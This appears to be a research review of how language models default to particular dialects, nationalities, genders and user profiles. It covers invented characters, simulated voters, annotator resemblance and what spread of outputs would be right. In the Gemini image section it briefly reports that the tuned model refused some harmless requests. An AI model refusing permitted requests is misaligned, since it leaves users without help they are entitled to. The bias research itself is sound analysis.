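The study also covered nine languages, where the content of the SFT data seems to matter most. On a test of finding answers in a passage, Tülu 2 improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six. Tülu's developers had aimed for an English assistant, but 13 per cent of its SFT examples happened to be in other languages, compared with 0.1 per cent of Zephyr's.

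Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Tuning increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to their agreement with people in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

### Training text, raters and filters

The most obvious cause of a default is the share of each variety in the training text. In the six corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, American spellings made up 73 to 87 per cent of the matched pairs. American forms were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets, at 76 per cent overall and 81 per cent in the preference and safety data. These shares are consistent with a default to American English, but none of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on different shares.

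Gervásio 8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for Portugal, has practically the same default dialect as Llama 3.1 8B. AMALIA, which was trained on European Portuguese during pre-training as well as later, writes it by default. This suggests that changing the data late in training may not be enough to change the default, but the models differ in many other ways.

If the share of training text matters, it may do so without making the model process dialects through the standard. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) examined the internal activity of five models as they read the same travel phrases in MSA and 25 dialects. If the models had routed dialect through MSA, the activity should have resembled MSA more than the other varieties. Instead, each variety accounted for a nearly equal share of the resemblance, about 1/26.

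Sallouh and colleagues conclude that the bias arises elsewhere, perhaps in the training data or in how the model chooses tokens, but they don't test these explanations. Their experiment concerns how models read dialect, so it doesn't show what happens when models start to write.

Another possible cause is that raters prefer familiar text. The results of *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models, fit this idea. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 gave higher average scores to replies in mainstream English than to the same replies in African American English, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

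But Mire and colleagues used rules to produce the African American English. On text written by people, nine of the reward models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. This text was mostly tweets and had no prompts, so it was also unlike what reward models normally score. Neither test shows how reward models would score a natural reply in the dialect.

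A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased assistant. The reward model behind Starling, one of the assistants that Ryan and colleagues tested, rated 99.4 per cent of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the assistant didn't seem to acquire this bias.

Kou and colleagues therefore measured how much the DPO step changed the language model's probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After they adjusted for length and each reply's initial probability, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lines. The average difference was 0.020 in log-probability per token, which adds up to a factor of about seven in probability over 100 tokens.

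The result is less certain than "all ten" suggests. Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plan, and their planned analysis showed a clear effect in only two lines. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and slang, so it can't show that prestige is the reason.

The researchers then repeated DPO on a smaller OLMo 2 model, adding pairs in which a reply in African American English or Singlish was preferred to its standard version. Matching on dialect features that were absent from the added pairs didn't increase when these pairs made up 14 per cent of the data, but it did at 33 per cent. Preference data can therefore change how a model replies, but this change required far more dialect than the original data contained. Fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts in the preference data for OLMo 2 7B showed any of the dialect features.

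None of these studies varied who the raters were, so any link between the raters' backgrounds and a model's dialect is an inference. In three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues compared, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

Quality filters are also a plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for this. A filter that scores edited, formal prose highly would remove more dialect than standard writing. The filter that Cheng and colleagues built kept a slightly larger share of Cantonese documents (6.6 per cent) than of documents in standard written Chinese (5.6 per cent). But they wanted Cantonese text, and a developer who filters the whole web for a general assistant may not notice if the filter removes it.

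*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that disparities between dialects enter at every stage of building a model, and that fixing one of them leaves the underlying gap in place. It therefore argues against looking for a single source.

### What happens to people's own writing

A model's default can also affect text that people write themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared short essays that Indian and American participants wrote with or without suggestions from a model. Without suggestions, lexical diversity (the variety of words used) was 0.41 standard deviations lower in the Indians' essays than in the Americans'. With suggestions, the difference shrank to 0.04 because the Indians' lexical diversity rose while the Americans' hardly changed.

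A program trained to tell Indian from American authors also did worse on the essays written with suggestions, so the convergence wasn't limited to lexical diversity. Neither measure shows that the Indian participants adopted American spelling or grammar, and a wider vocabulary could count as an improvement. All the essays in this comparison that used suggestions were written while they were on screen, so it can't show whether people keep writing this way after turning them off.

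## Whom does a model imagine when no person is described?

A request may leave out who a person is, as well as which country or dialect is meant. A model asked for a story about a doctor has to invent the character, the best answer to "What book should I read next?" depends on who is asking, and a rating of how offensive a comment is depends on who reads it. Researchers have looked for default people by studying which characters models invent, which users their answers suit, and which human raters their judgements resemble.

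### The people models invent

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 a completed personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the person who had filled it in. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as whether the person tends to keep in the background on social occasions. It doesn't mention age, gender, race or location, but the models had to supply all of these. Each model invented 826 people, and the researchers repeated the exercise ten times.

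The invented people were 28 to 32 years old on average and mostly lived in large American cities such as Chicago and Los Angeles, with London as the only exception. None was Muslim or Jewish. Gender varied much more between models, as the percentages in the table show. The table's effective number is the measure of variety from the four-member example, applied to genders.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | Effective number of genders | White |
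|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 3.0 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 1.6 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |

Most of Claude's other characters were Asian, and no more than 1 per cent of any model's characters were Black. The figures hardly changed between repetitions, so they reflect stable tendencies rather than chance. GPT-4o's characters varied the most in gender, though its share of non-binary characters was far above that of any real population.

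The opposite gender skews are hard to explain by training text alone, because companies train their models on much of the same web text. Something later in training probably contributes.

The request did contain some clues about the people, however, because GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group that was 19 years old on average and about four-fifths women. GPT-3.5 and Claude might therefore have produced mostly women partly because they guessed correctly from the answers. But the Llama models produced mostly men from the same answers, and all five models made the people about ten years too old.

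Personality answers can also work as demographic cues. Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose from 29 to 89 per cent in GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent in Claude. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary in real people. Some of GPT-4o's original 29 per cent may also be due to particular answers, so it isn't a clean measure of the model's default when no person is described.

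*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used prompts closer to the doctor story. One was for a short video script about "an American person working as a medical doctor", and other versions, in Hindi, Swahili or Hausa, were for a script about a doctor from a country where people speak the language. The models reproduced each country's gender patterns when asked about them, but their scripts in local languages skewed male. Similarly, GPT-4o was better at describing survey answers than at sampling from them.

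Grammar may add to the skew in some languages. The word for "person" in the Hindi prompt, *vyakti*, is masculine and takes masculine verb forms, which might suggest a man. Swahili has no masculine or feminine forms, so its prompt has no such cue.

Models also reuse characters' names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counted characters' names in batches of 200 stories. In the models that repeated names most, the most common names each occurred 30 to 75 times per batch. If each occurrence was in a different story, each of these names appeared in 15 to 38 per cent of the stories. Elara and Elias Thorne are typical examples.

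Few real people are called Elara, so models can't default to the name simply by choosing whatever is most common in the world. GPT-5.5's habit of naming Valparaíso as its random city can't be explained that way either. Models from different companies can also share a default. Even in a test designed to reduce repetition, Elowen was among the top three names for both OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

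Counting full names can hide some of the repetition. In the same test, the three most common names from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which count as three different names. A repeated name also doesn't always mean a repeated nationality, since a reader can hardly tell which country a character named Elara comes from.

### When invented people vote

A default that looks harmless in one character can distort a whole simulated population. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with 1,000 people for each US state, whose combinations of age, sex, race and state followed census data. Models then added varying amounts of detail to these people:

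- nothing beyond the census attributes
- income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists
- open-ended details as well, such as political affiliation and leisure interests
- a free-form description of the person

A model then read each profile and chose a presidential candidate on that person's behalf. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the details and cast the votes, the profiles with only census attributes came closest to the actual 2024 result. The more detail the model had written, the better the Democrats did, and they won every state when the profiles were free-form descriptions. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democrats, although the real results were probably in the models' training data.

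To make Wyoming vote Democratic, a model must lean Democratic as well as sharpen majorities. If it only sharpened them, by assigning every member of a group the party that 55 per cent of the group supports, it would make Wyoming more Republican and California more Democratic.

Some of that lean may come from the descriptions. They grew more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more, often using words like "love", "proud" and "community" and showing few signs of hardship. The invented people also increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

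The model that casts the votes could add its own lean, for instance by treating a warm description as a sign that someone is a Democrat. Li and colleagues therefore had other models vote on behalf of the same people. They found the problem across models, although one they tried, Yi-34B, strongly favoured Republicans.

Matching a simulated population to the census on age, sex and race therefore doesn't make it representative in other respects. As with the nationality of doctors, the distortion is visible only in the aggregate.

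### The user a model writes for

People rarely say who they are when they ask a question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five test sets. It labelled 76 per cent open-ended and 18 per cent incomplete, meaning they lacked information essential to an answer. A good answer to one of the paper's examples, "Is coffee good for you?", depends on whether the person has high blood pressure.

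To find out whom the default answers suit, the researchers had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 queries for each of several user attributes, such as age, income, cultural background and expertise. They told it nothing about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different users. For age, it rated each answer separately for children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors.

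The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit young or middle-aged adults from Western cultures with middle to high incomes.

People rated answers to only 75 of the queries, 25 each for age, culture and income. The rank correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The finding about income therefore depends almost entirely on one model's ratings of what richer and poorer people need, while the finding about age has somewhat better support. Malaviya and colleagues say that a firm conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and models.

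Missing information about the user can also change which model seems better. In a comparison on 100 queries without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 per cent. When both the models and the raters received details about the user, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53 to 33 per cent.

In preference training, a rater who doesn't know who asked a question has to imagine a user or judge by something else, such as style. Training on these ratings could favour answers that suit the users raters imagine, which would give a model a default user even if nobody chose one. The study doesn't test whether this happens.

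Age defaults also appear in models that accept spoken requests. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most of these models gave more adult-like answers when nothing indicated the user's age. They adapted readily when told that the user was a child, but much less well when told that the user was an adult. When the voice was the only clue to age, their answers shifted towards those suited to children, whatever the speaker's age. Switching from text to speech can therefore change the default user from an adult to a child.

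### Guessing the user from cues

Some questions are hard to answer without guessing who the user is. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studies how stereotypes affect the way models tailor answers, includes "What are some games appropriate for my age?" and a request for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. A model can ask for the user's age or culture, infer it from something else the user has written, or give a general answer.

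A good inference is hard to tell from a stereotype if all the test users fit the stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which describes models as fabricating user profiles, therefore includes some invented users who defy expectations for their occupation. Each of these users mentions three facts and leaves most of 15 attributes unstated. A model that fills in the rest from the occupation alone will be wrong.

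The form of the cue makes a large difference. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways and collected about 10.5 million answers. It tested each of the three attributes on eight kinds of task, such as health advice, salary suggestions and judging who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, giving 24 combinations in which to look for differences between groups.

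When the user stated the attribute, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. They differed in 9 when the model saw an earlier conversation written by a real person from the group, and in only one when the system prompt included a name typical of the group. With 24 tests at the researchers' 1 per cent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is about one in five, so that single result could easily be due to chance.

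Weeber and colleagues infer that the models don't connect a name or a conversation with the same internal representation as an explicit label. They measured only the models' answers, so they can't confirm this. The result for conversations is also uncertain because the experiment used just five conversations per group and didn't control their topics. The answers may have differed because of the topics rather than the groups people belonged to.

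When the models judged personal disputes from an online forum, every kind of cue about the user made them agree less often with the forum's verdict, by up to 7 percentage points. Naming a group changed the result, so the models didn't treat an undescribed user just like a user from any of the named groups.

### Whose judgements do the ratings resemble?

Researchers and companies also use models as judges, for example to label comments as offensive. People disagree about such labels, so a model's ratings can be closer to those of some groups than others.

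*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compares models' ratings with those in POPQUORN, a dataset in which people with known demographics rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. GPT-4o and Claude rated the same texts on the same five-point scales, with prompts that didn't describe a rater. Their ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and about 0.15 for politeness. Gender made no significant difference, and demographics explained little of the overall variation in the distance between the models' ratings and people's.

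Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models, including the base and tuned versions of 11. Instead of comparing single ratings, they compared the model's probabilities for the five options, $p$, with the shares of a group's raters who chose each option, $q$. Their similarity score is

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}(p_j - q_j)\right|$$

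The sum measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly, and a score of 0 means they have all their probability at opposite ends of the scale.

One Reddit comment in the data shows why this is more informative than an average. Of the four men who rated it, two chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one. Of the four women, two chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but the similarity between their ratings is only 0.75.

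When the prompt didn't describe the rater, the models' ratings were most similar to those of White and college-educated people. Average similarity was higher for White raters than for Black raters, by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned models. Multiplied by the four steps of the scale, these gaps are equivalent to moving about 36 per cent of the probability by one step in base models and 19 per cent in tuned models.

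The models showed no gender default, with gaps between men and women below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most tuned models to the youngest, so post-training seems to reverse the direction of the age gap.

Comparisons between base and tuned models need some care because tuned models put most of their probability on one or two options, which affects the score. Occhipinti and colleagues found smaller gaps when they compared groups with equal numbers of raters per text, although the order of the groups mostly stayed the same. Their offensiveness and politeness ratings also come from POPQUORN, so their agreement with Schäfer and colleagues is not fully independent.

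*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) looked for defaults by having five models play a character called Blake, who had to reply to another called Alex in 100 situations, such as a supervisor whose employee wants to present a project to senior management. Tan and Lee then gave both characters an identity of the same kind, such as an age group or a religion, and measured how much the meaning of the reply changed. They took the identities that changed it least to be the ones the model had already assumed.

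For Blake, the smallest changes usually came from calling the character middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, average-looking, centrist, White or atheist. The evidence for "male", which the paper's abstract also lists, is mixed, since the smallest change for Blake came from "male" in two models and from "female" in two. The models leaned consistently towards men only for Alex, the person receiving the reply.

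### Why closeness is not imagination

Any set of ratings is closer to some groups' ratings than to others', even if it comes from a formula that counts swear words. So the closeness of a model's ratings to those of White raters doesn't show that the model imagines a White person.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average offensiveness rating from White raters in the data from Occhipinti and colleagues was 0.018 below the average for all raters, and the average from Black raters was 0.052 above it. A model that predicted the overall average perfectly would be almost three times as far from the Black average as from the White one, without imagining anybody. White people gave about three-quarters of the offensiveness ratings that Schäfer and colleagues used, so the overall average is bound to be close to theirs.

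A model could imagine a Black woman every time and still produce ratings closest to those of White men. When Occhipinti and colleagues told tuned models to answer as a Black person, the models' ratings became less similar to those of Black raters, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The instruction raised their offensiveness ratings by 0.080, more than the real difference of 0.052. Telling the models to answer as a woman raised those ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average.

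Telling the tuned models to answer as a White person also changed their ratings, lowering them by 0.026 for offensiveness, so their default did not match the White rater they simulate on request.

Another way to find a model's default persona is to look for the identity that changes the output least when the prompt mentions it. Schäfer and colleagues also tried this, and the results conflicted with their first method's, which measured the distance from human raters and found no gender effect. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.29 points when the prompt described a non-binary person, compared with 0.18 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. Irrelevant details such as a house number, a star sign or a favourite colour also changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than demographics did, though without a consistent pattern. The researchers concluded that they could not infer a single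 default persona.

A label can also change a reply because it triggers a stereotype. In Tan and Lee's experiment, one model began to call Alex "honey" or "kid" when Blake was old and Alex was young. This shows how the model portrays old people, but it doesn't show that Blake was middle-aged when no age was given. Conversely, "average-looking" may change little because it adds so little information.

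A model's internal activity would give more direct evidence. Arif and colleagues compared this activity with and without the name of a country, and a similar comparison is possible for descriptions of people. Invented characters are the easiest case because the model has to write down who they are.

### Identities that go without saying

"Average-looking" and "able-bodied" sound odd partly because people seldom mention these traits. Linguists call such categories unmarked. In English grammar, the ending "-s" marks the plural "doctors", while the singular "doctor" is unmarked. The linguist Linda Waugh applied the idea to social groups in 1982, noting that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender and that American texts usually mention a person's race only if the person isn't White.

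Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used this idea in *Marked Personas* to study how models describe people. They collected 2,700 self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then used a statistical test to find words that were significantly more common for a group than for the unmarked group. For Asian women, a word had to distinguish their descriptions from those of White people and also from those of men.

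The models used more words from a list of racial stereotypes than people did with the same prompt, but only words that sound positive. For example, GPT-4 described one Black man as tall and athletic. A simple program could identify which group GPT-4 was describing with 96 per cent accuracy, even after the researchers removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender.

The researchers chose White and male as the unmarked groups in advance, based on earlier studies of web text. Their method measures how differently a model describes everyone else, so it can't show which identity is the default.

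Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) made the same choice in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* when they tested five newer open models. Descriptions of non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people contained more marked words than those of other groups and varied less in meaning. Descriptions of men were among the most varied. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the answers for Hispanic people were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other ethnic groups.

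This limits how much a user gains by naming a group. Asking for a non-binary doctor produces one when the default would not, but ten such requests may produce ten similar people. Ten requests for a male doctor would probably produce more variety.

Markedness also complicates counting. A form with a field for race, like the one in *The Personality Trap*, makes a model write "White" where a story might not mention race. If stories mention race mainly for people who aren't White, a count of explicit mentions will find mostly minorities, even if the model and its readers treat nearly all the other characters as White. An audit using forms and an audit using stories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whom the same model leaves out.

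### When "unknown" is the right answer

Sometimes the best response is to leave a person's identity open. Parrish and colleagues test whether models do this in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, published in 2021. In its ambiguous examples, a short text mentions two people from different groups, and a question asks which of them fits a description, but the text doesn't give enough information to tell. If a man and a woman attended a meeting and the question is which of them was the secretary, the correct answer is "unknown".

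A second version of each question adds the missing fact, and the model then has to name the right person, so it can't do well by always answering "unknown". When the fact was missing, early models often answered with a stereotype instead. The benchmark is still used, for example in the bias evaluations that Anthropic lists in one of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

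Pronoun tests use a similar idea and date from at least 2018. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could refer to either person. Researchers can ask a model who was late, then replace "she" with "he" and ask again. If the answer changes from the nurse to the doctor, the model has used a stereotype about jobs to decide something the sentence leaves open.

A good score on these tests is weak evidence of how a model will portray a doctor in a story, since the model could answer every ambiguous question correctly and still name every doctor Amelia. BBQ offers "unknown" as an answer, and a model can learn to choose it whenever the text lacks the necessary fact. A model writing a story rarely has that option, because the doctor needs a name and usually a pronoun.

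## What spread of answers would be right?

A model writing a story about a doctor has to decide who the doctor is, and over hundreds of stories its choices produce a mix of people. Anyone who calls that mix wrong needs another mix to compare it with. Both the obvious complaint that models over-represent the majority and the remedy of copying the real population are less straightforward than they sound.

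### Is the default even the largest group?

Models sometimes default to a group that is a minority in reality. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared official labour statistics with over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the gender that dominated the profiles was the minority in the actual workforce. For example, women are 23 per cent of American chefs but made up between 59 and 100 per cent of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

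On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points lower in the profiles than in the workforce, and the share of Black workers was 9 points lower. Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12, so race didn't simply follow the majority either. In the personality-questionnaire test, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-4o's characters were White. Mentioning a job may change the race a model defaults to, although the two tests also used different models.

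A default can also follow a stereotype without following the numbers. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations from ten tuned models. In the median occupation, men are 47.3 per cent of American workers, and people's ratings of how male each job seems have a median of 56.5 per cent. The median male share in the stories was below 20 per cent for every model. Yet when the researchers ranked the occupations by male share in the stories, the order matched the stereotype ratings better than the labour statistics for all ten models. The models had shifted most jobs towards women but roughly kept the stereotyped order.

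Chen and colleagues suspect that tuning caused the shift, because GPT-2 XL, a much older model without such tuning, gave 82 per cent of its stories a male lead. GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Models differ in which answers they default to, which they would not do if they all defaulted to the largest group. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found little agreement among nine open models that generated preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model quickly converged on its own favoured answers. Models also favour particular answers when all the options are equally likely. When Jang and colleagues asked five other model families for a random number from 1 to 100, their most common answers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

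### Five largest groups for one request

"The largest group" can mean several things. Suppose the world has five countries, A to E, and someone asks for a story about a doctor in a language spoken only in A to D. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Yardstick | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's doctors | 12 | 27 | 15 | 6 | 40 |
| Doctors who speak the language | 20 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
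| People likely to send the request | 25 | 20 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Doctors in the training text | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Stories that raters score highest | 20 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 0 |

Each row has a different most common nationality. A model calibrated to the training text has no error when measured against that text, but 47 per cent of the doctors it describes would need a different nationality to match the world's doctors, and 30 per cent would need one to match the people who ask.

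For the emergency number, the relevant group is the people likely to send the request. For the dialect of a translation, the readers matter more than the person who requests it. The training text at best approximates either group.

For the story, I don't expect any row to suit every purpose, and the literature doesn't contain one that does. Matching the world's doctors makes sense for a textbook about global health but would be odd for a novel set in a village in country B. Raters' preferences are the weakest candidate, because raters never judge the mix of answers.

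After choosing a reference population, developers must still decide whether a model's answers should match it. Van der Linden and colleagues build on an earlier audit of image search, which distinguished outputs that mirror reality, outputs that exaggerate it and outputs that give each group an equal share. For chefs, 23 per cent of outputs would be women if they mirrored reality, and 50 per cent if the shares were equal. Van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce rather than an ideal, because copying them can make existing inequities look natural.

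In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has no meaning without a stated context, so the people who use a model or are affected by it should specify which differences count. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a love story about a nurse, defaulted to a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words made the nurse male, same-sex couples became more common, a change that a target for gender alone would miss.

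### A million invented Koreans

Even when everyone agrees to copy one country's official statistics, it matters which official count they use. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined the chipmaker Nvidia's dataset of one million fictional Koreans. A statistical model generated each person's sex, age and province, and a language model wrote the descriptions. Song and Hong sorted these people into 204 combinations of sex, age group and province, then calculated what percentage would have to move to another combination to match each official count.

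| Official count of adults | Percentage that would have to move |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals | 0.56 |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 1.42 |
| 2025 census, Korean nationals | 1.39 |

The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreigners, while the census counts people who live in the country. The date of the figures matters as much as whom they count. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2 per cent of the dataset's adults, the same share as on the register in January 2025. By April 2026 the population had aged and the register's share had risen to 16.3 per cent, so an auditor using the latest figures would report that the dataset had too few old people.

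These distances are tiny compared with those of a collapsed default. A model that always picked country A in the five-country example would be 45 points from the closest row and 88 from the furthest. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has collapsed than to decide what spread of answers it should give instead. The choice of reference population matters a great deal once a model is roughly right, or when the candidate populations differ as much as those five rows do.

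Correct shares don't guarantee a realistic population either. Suppose half of all people favour both a tax and a ban, and the other half favour neither. A simulation that assigns the two opinions independently gets both totals right, but half of its simulated people favour only one of the two, which no real person does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of simulating groups in the World Values Survey. A model fine-tuned on demographic groups came closer to the real answers to individual questions than a model told to play a persona, but it was worse at reproducing how answers go together, which neither model did well.

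### When a model is too varied

Once there is a target, a model can miss it in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The ratio $R$ is the model's collision probability, $C$, divided by the target's. A target with shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent has a $C$ of 0.375. The collapsed model, with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, has a $C$ of 0.94, so its $R$ is 2.5. A model that gives all four members equal shares has an $R$ of 0.67, so it is over-dispersed, meaning more varied than the target.

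In one experiment, four small tuned models answered questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey as members of demographic groups. Two models were from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Ratios compared the variety of the models' answers with that of human answers. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, so its answers varied about as much as people's did.

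But a model's answers can have the right amount of variety and still be wrong. Before fine-tuning, all these models, including Qwen3.5-2B, had a median distance of at least 0.32 from the real distribution, meaning about a third of the probability was in the wrong place. Fine-tuning on real people's answers reduced the distance to between 0.06 and 0.11. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models also had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on too few examples could do harm, however, as when Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before coming back down.

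The same models showed over-dispersion when they wrote programs. The researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of accepted Python solutions that people had submitted to programming contests.

| Model | $R$ before fine-tuning | $R$ after | Programs with valid syntax before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% |
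| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% |

The two over-dispersed models were also the two that often failed to write valid Python. The comparison excluded programs with invalid syntax but didn't check that the rest solved the problem, as every human program did, so some of the extra variety may be mistakes. The human set also includes several versions of a program by the same person, which makes people look less varied than they are. The evidence that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety towards a target is stronger than the evidence that the Qwen models wrote a wider range of working solutions than people did.

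The theory behind the result is simple. If $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the model's excess log loss on the target population, then

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

so a model that predicts the target well enough can't have much too little or much too much variety. In a further experiment with artificial languages, small models trained on limited data erred in both directions. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't inherently cause collapse, but it does require examples from the right population.

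### The Gemini images

The best-known attempt to impose variety failed publicly. In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate images of people, but it switched the feature off within three weeks. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that this followed misleading depictions of the race of historical figures. Some images showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

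Google's senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

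Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning itself, but the first fault can be explained in terms of underdetermined categories. A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity, but the setting largely determines it, so the right spread is narrow and a model that produces one is well calibrated. A rule that adds the same variety to every request ignores context, as a fixed default does.

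Later models from Google and other companies also over-represented some groups. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 showed nearly as much racial variety within occupations as the workforce, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common groups compared with 2.5. But the share of White workers was 44 percentage points too low in the typical occupation. Women made up 85 per cent of Gemini's software developers, compared with 20 per cent in reality, and 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers were Hispanic. The same model can evidently both overcorrect and stereotype. The researchers link the overcorrection to diversity tuning, but they tested only finished models and so couldn't isolate the tuning's effect.

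A count of over-represented groups can also exaggerate the problem. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, with a bias-reduction method applied, over-represented women in 68 per cent of occupations and men in none. But the gender gap in that study was only about 2 per cent, so most of these imbalances were probably slight.

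### Many groups, one character each

A set of stories can include every nationality in the right proportion and still contain very few kinds of people. Entropy separates the two levels:

$$H_{\text{characters}} = H_{\text{groups}} + \sum_i p_i H_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $H_i$ is the entropy of the characters within it. Suppose a model writes about ten nationalities equally often. The effective number of characters is 10 if each nationality has one stock character, and 50 if each has five equally common ones. Counting nationalities in an audit gives 10 in both cases.

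*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports this flattening in four models from 2023, including GPT-4. The researchers had the models answer open questions from the perspective of 16 American groups and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure for nearly every group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three.

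The models often wrote that non-binary people struggle because others ignore their pronouns. One human participant uses both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

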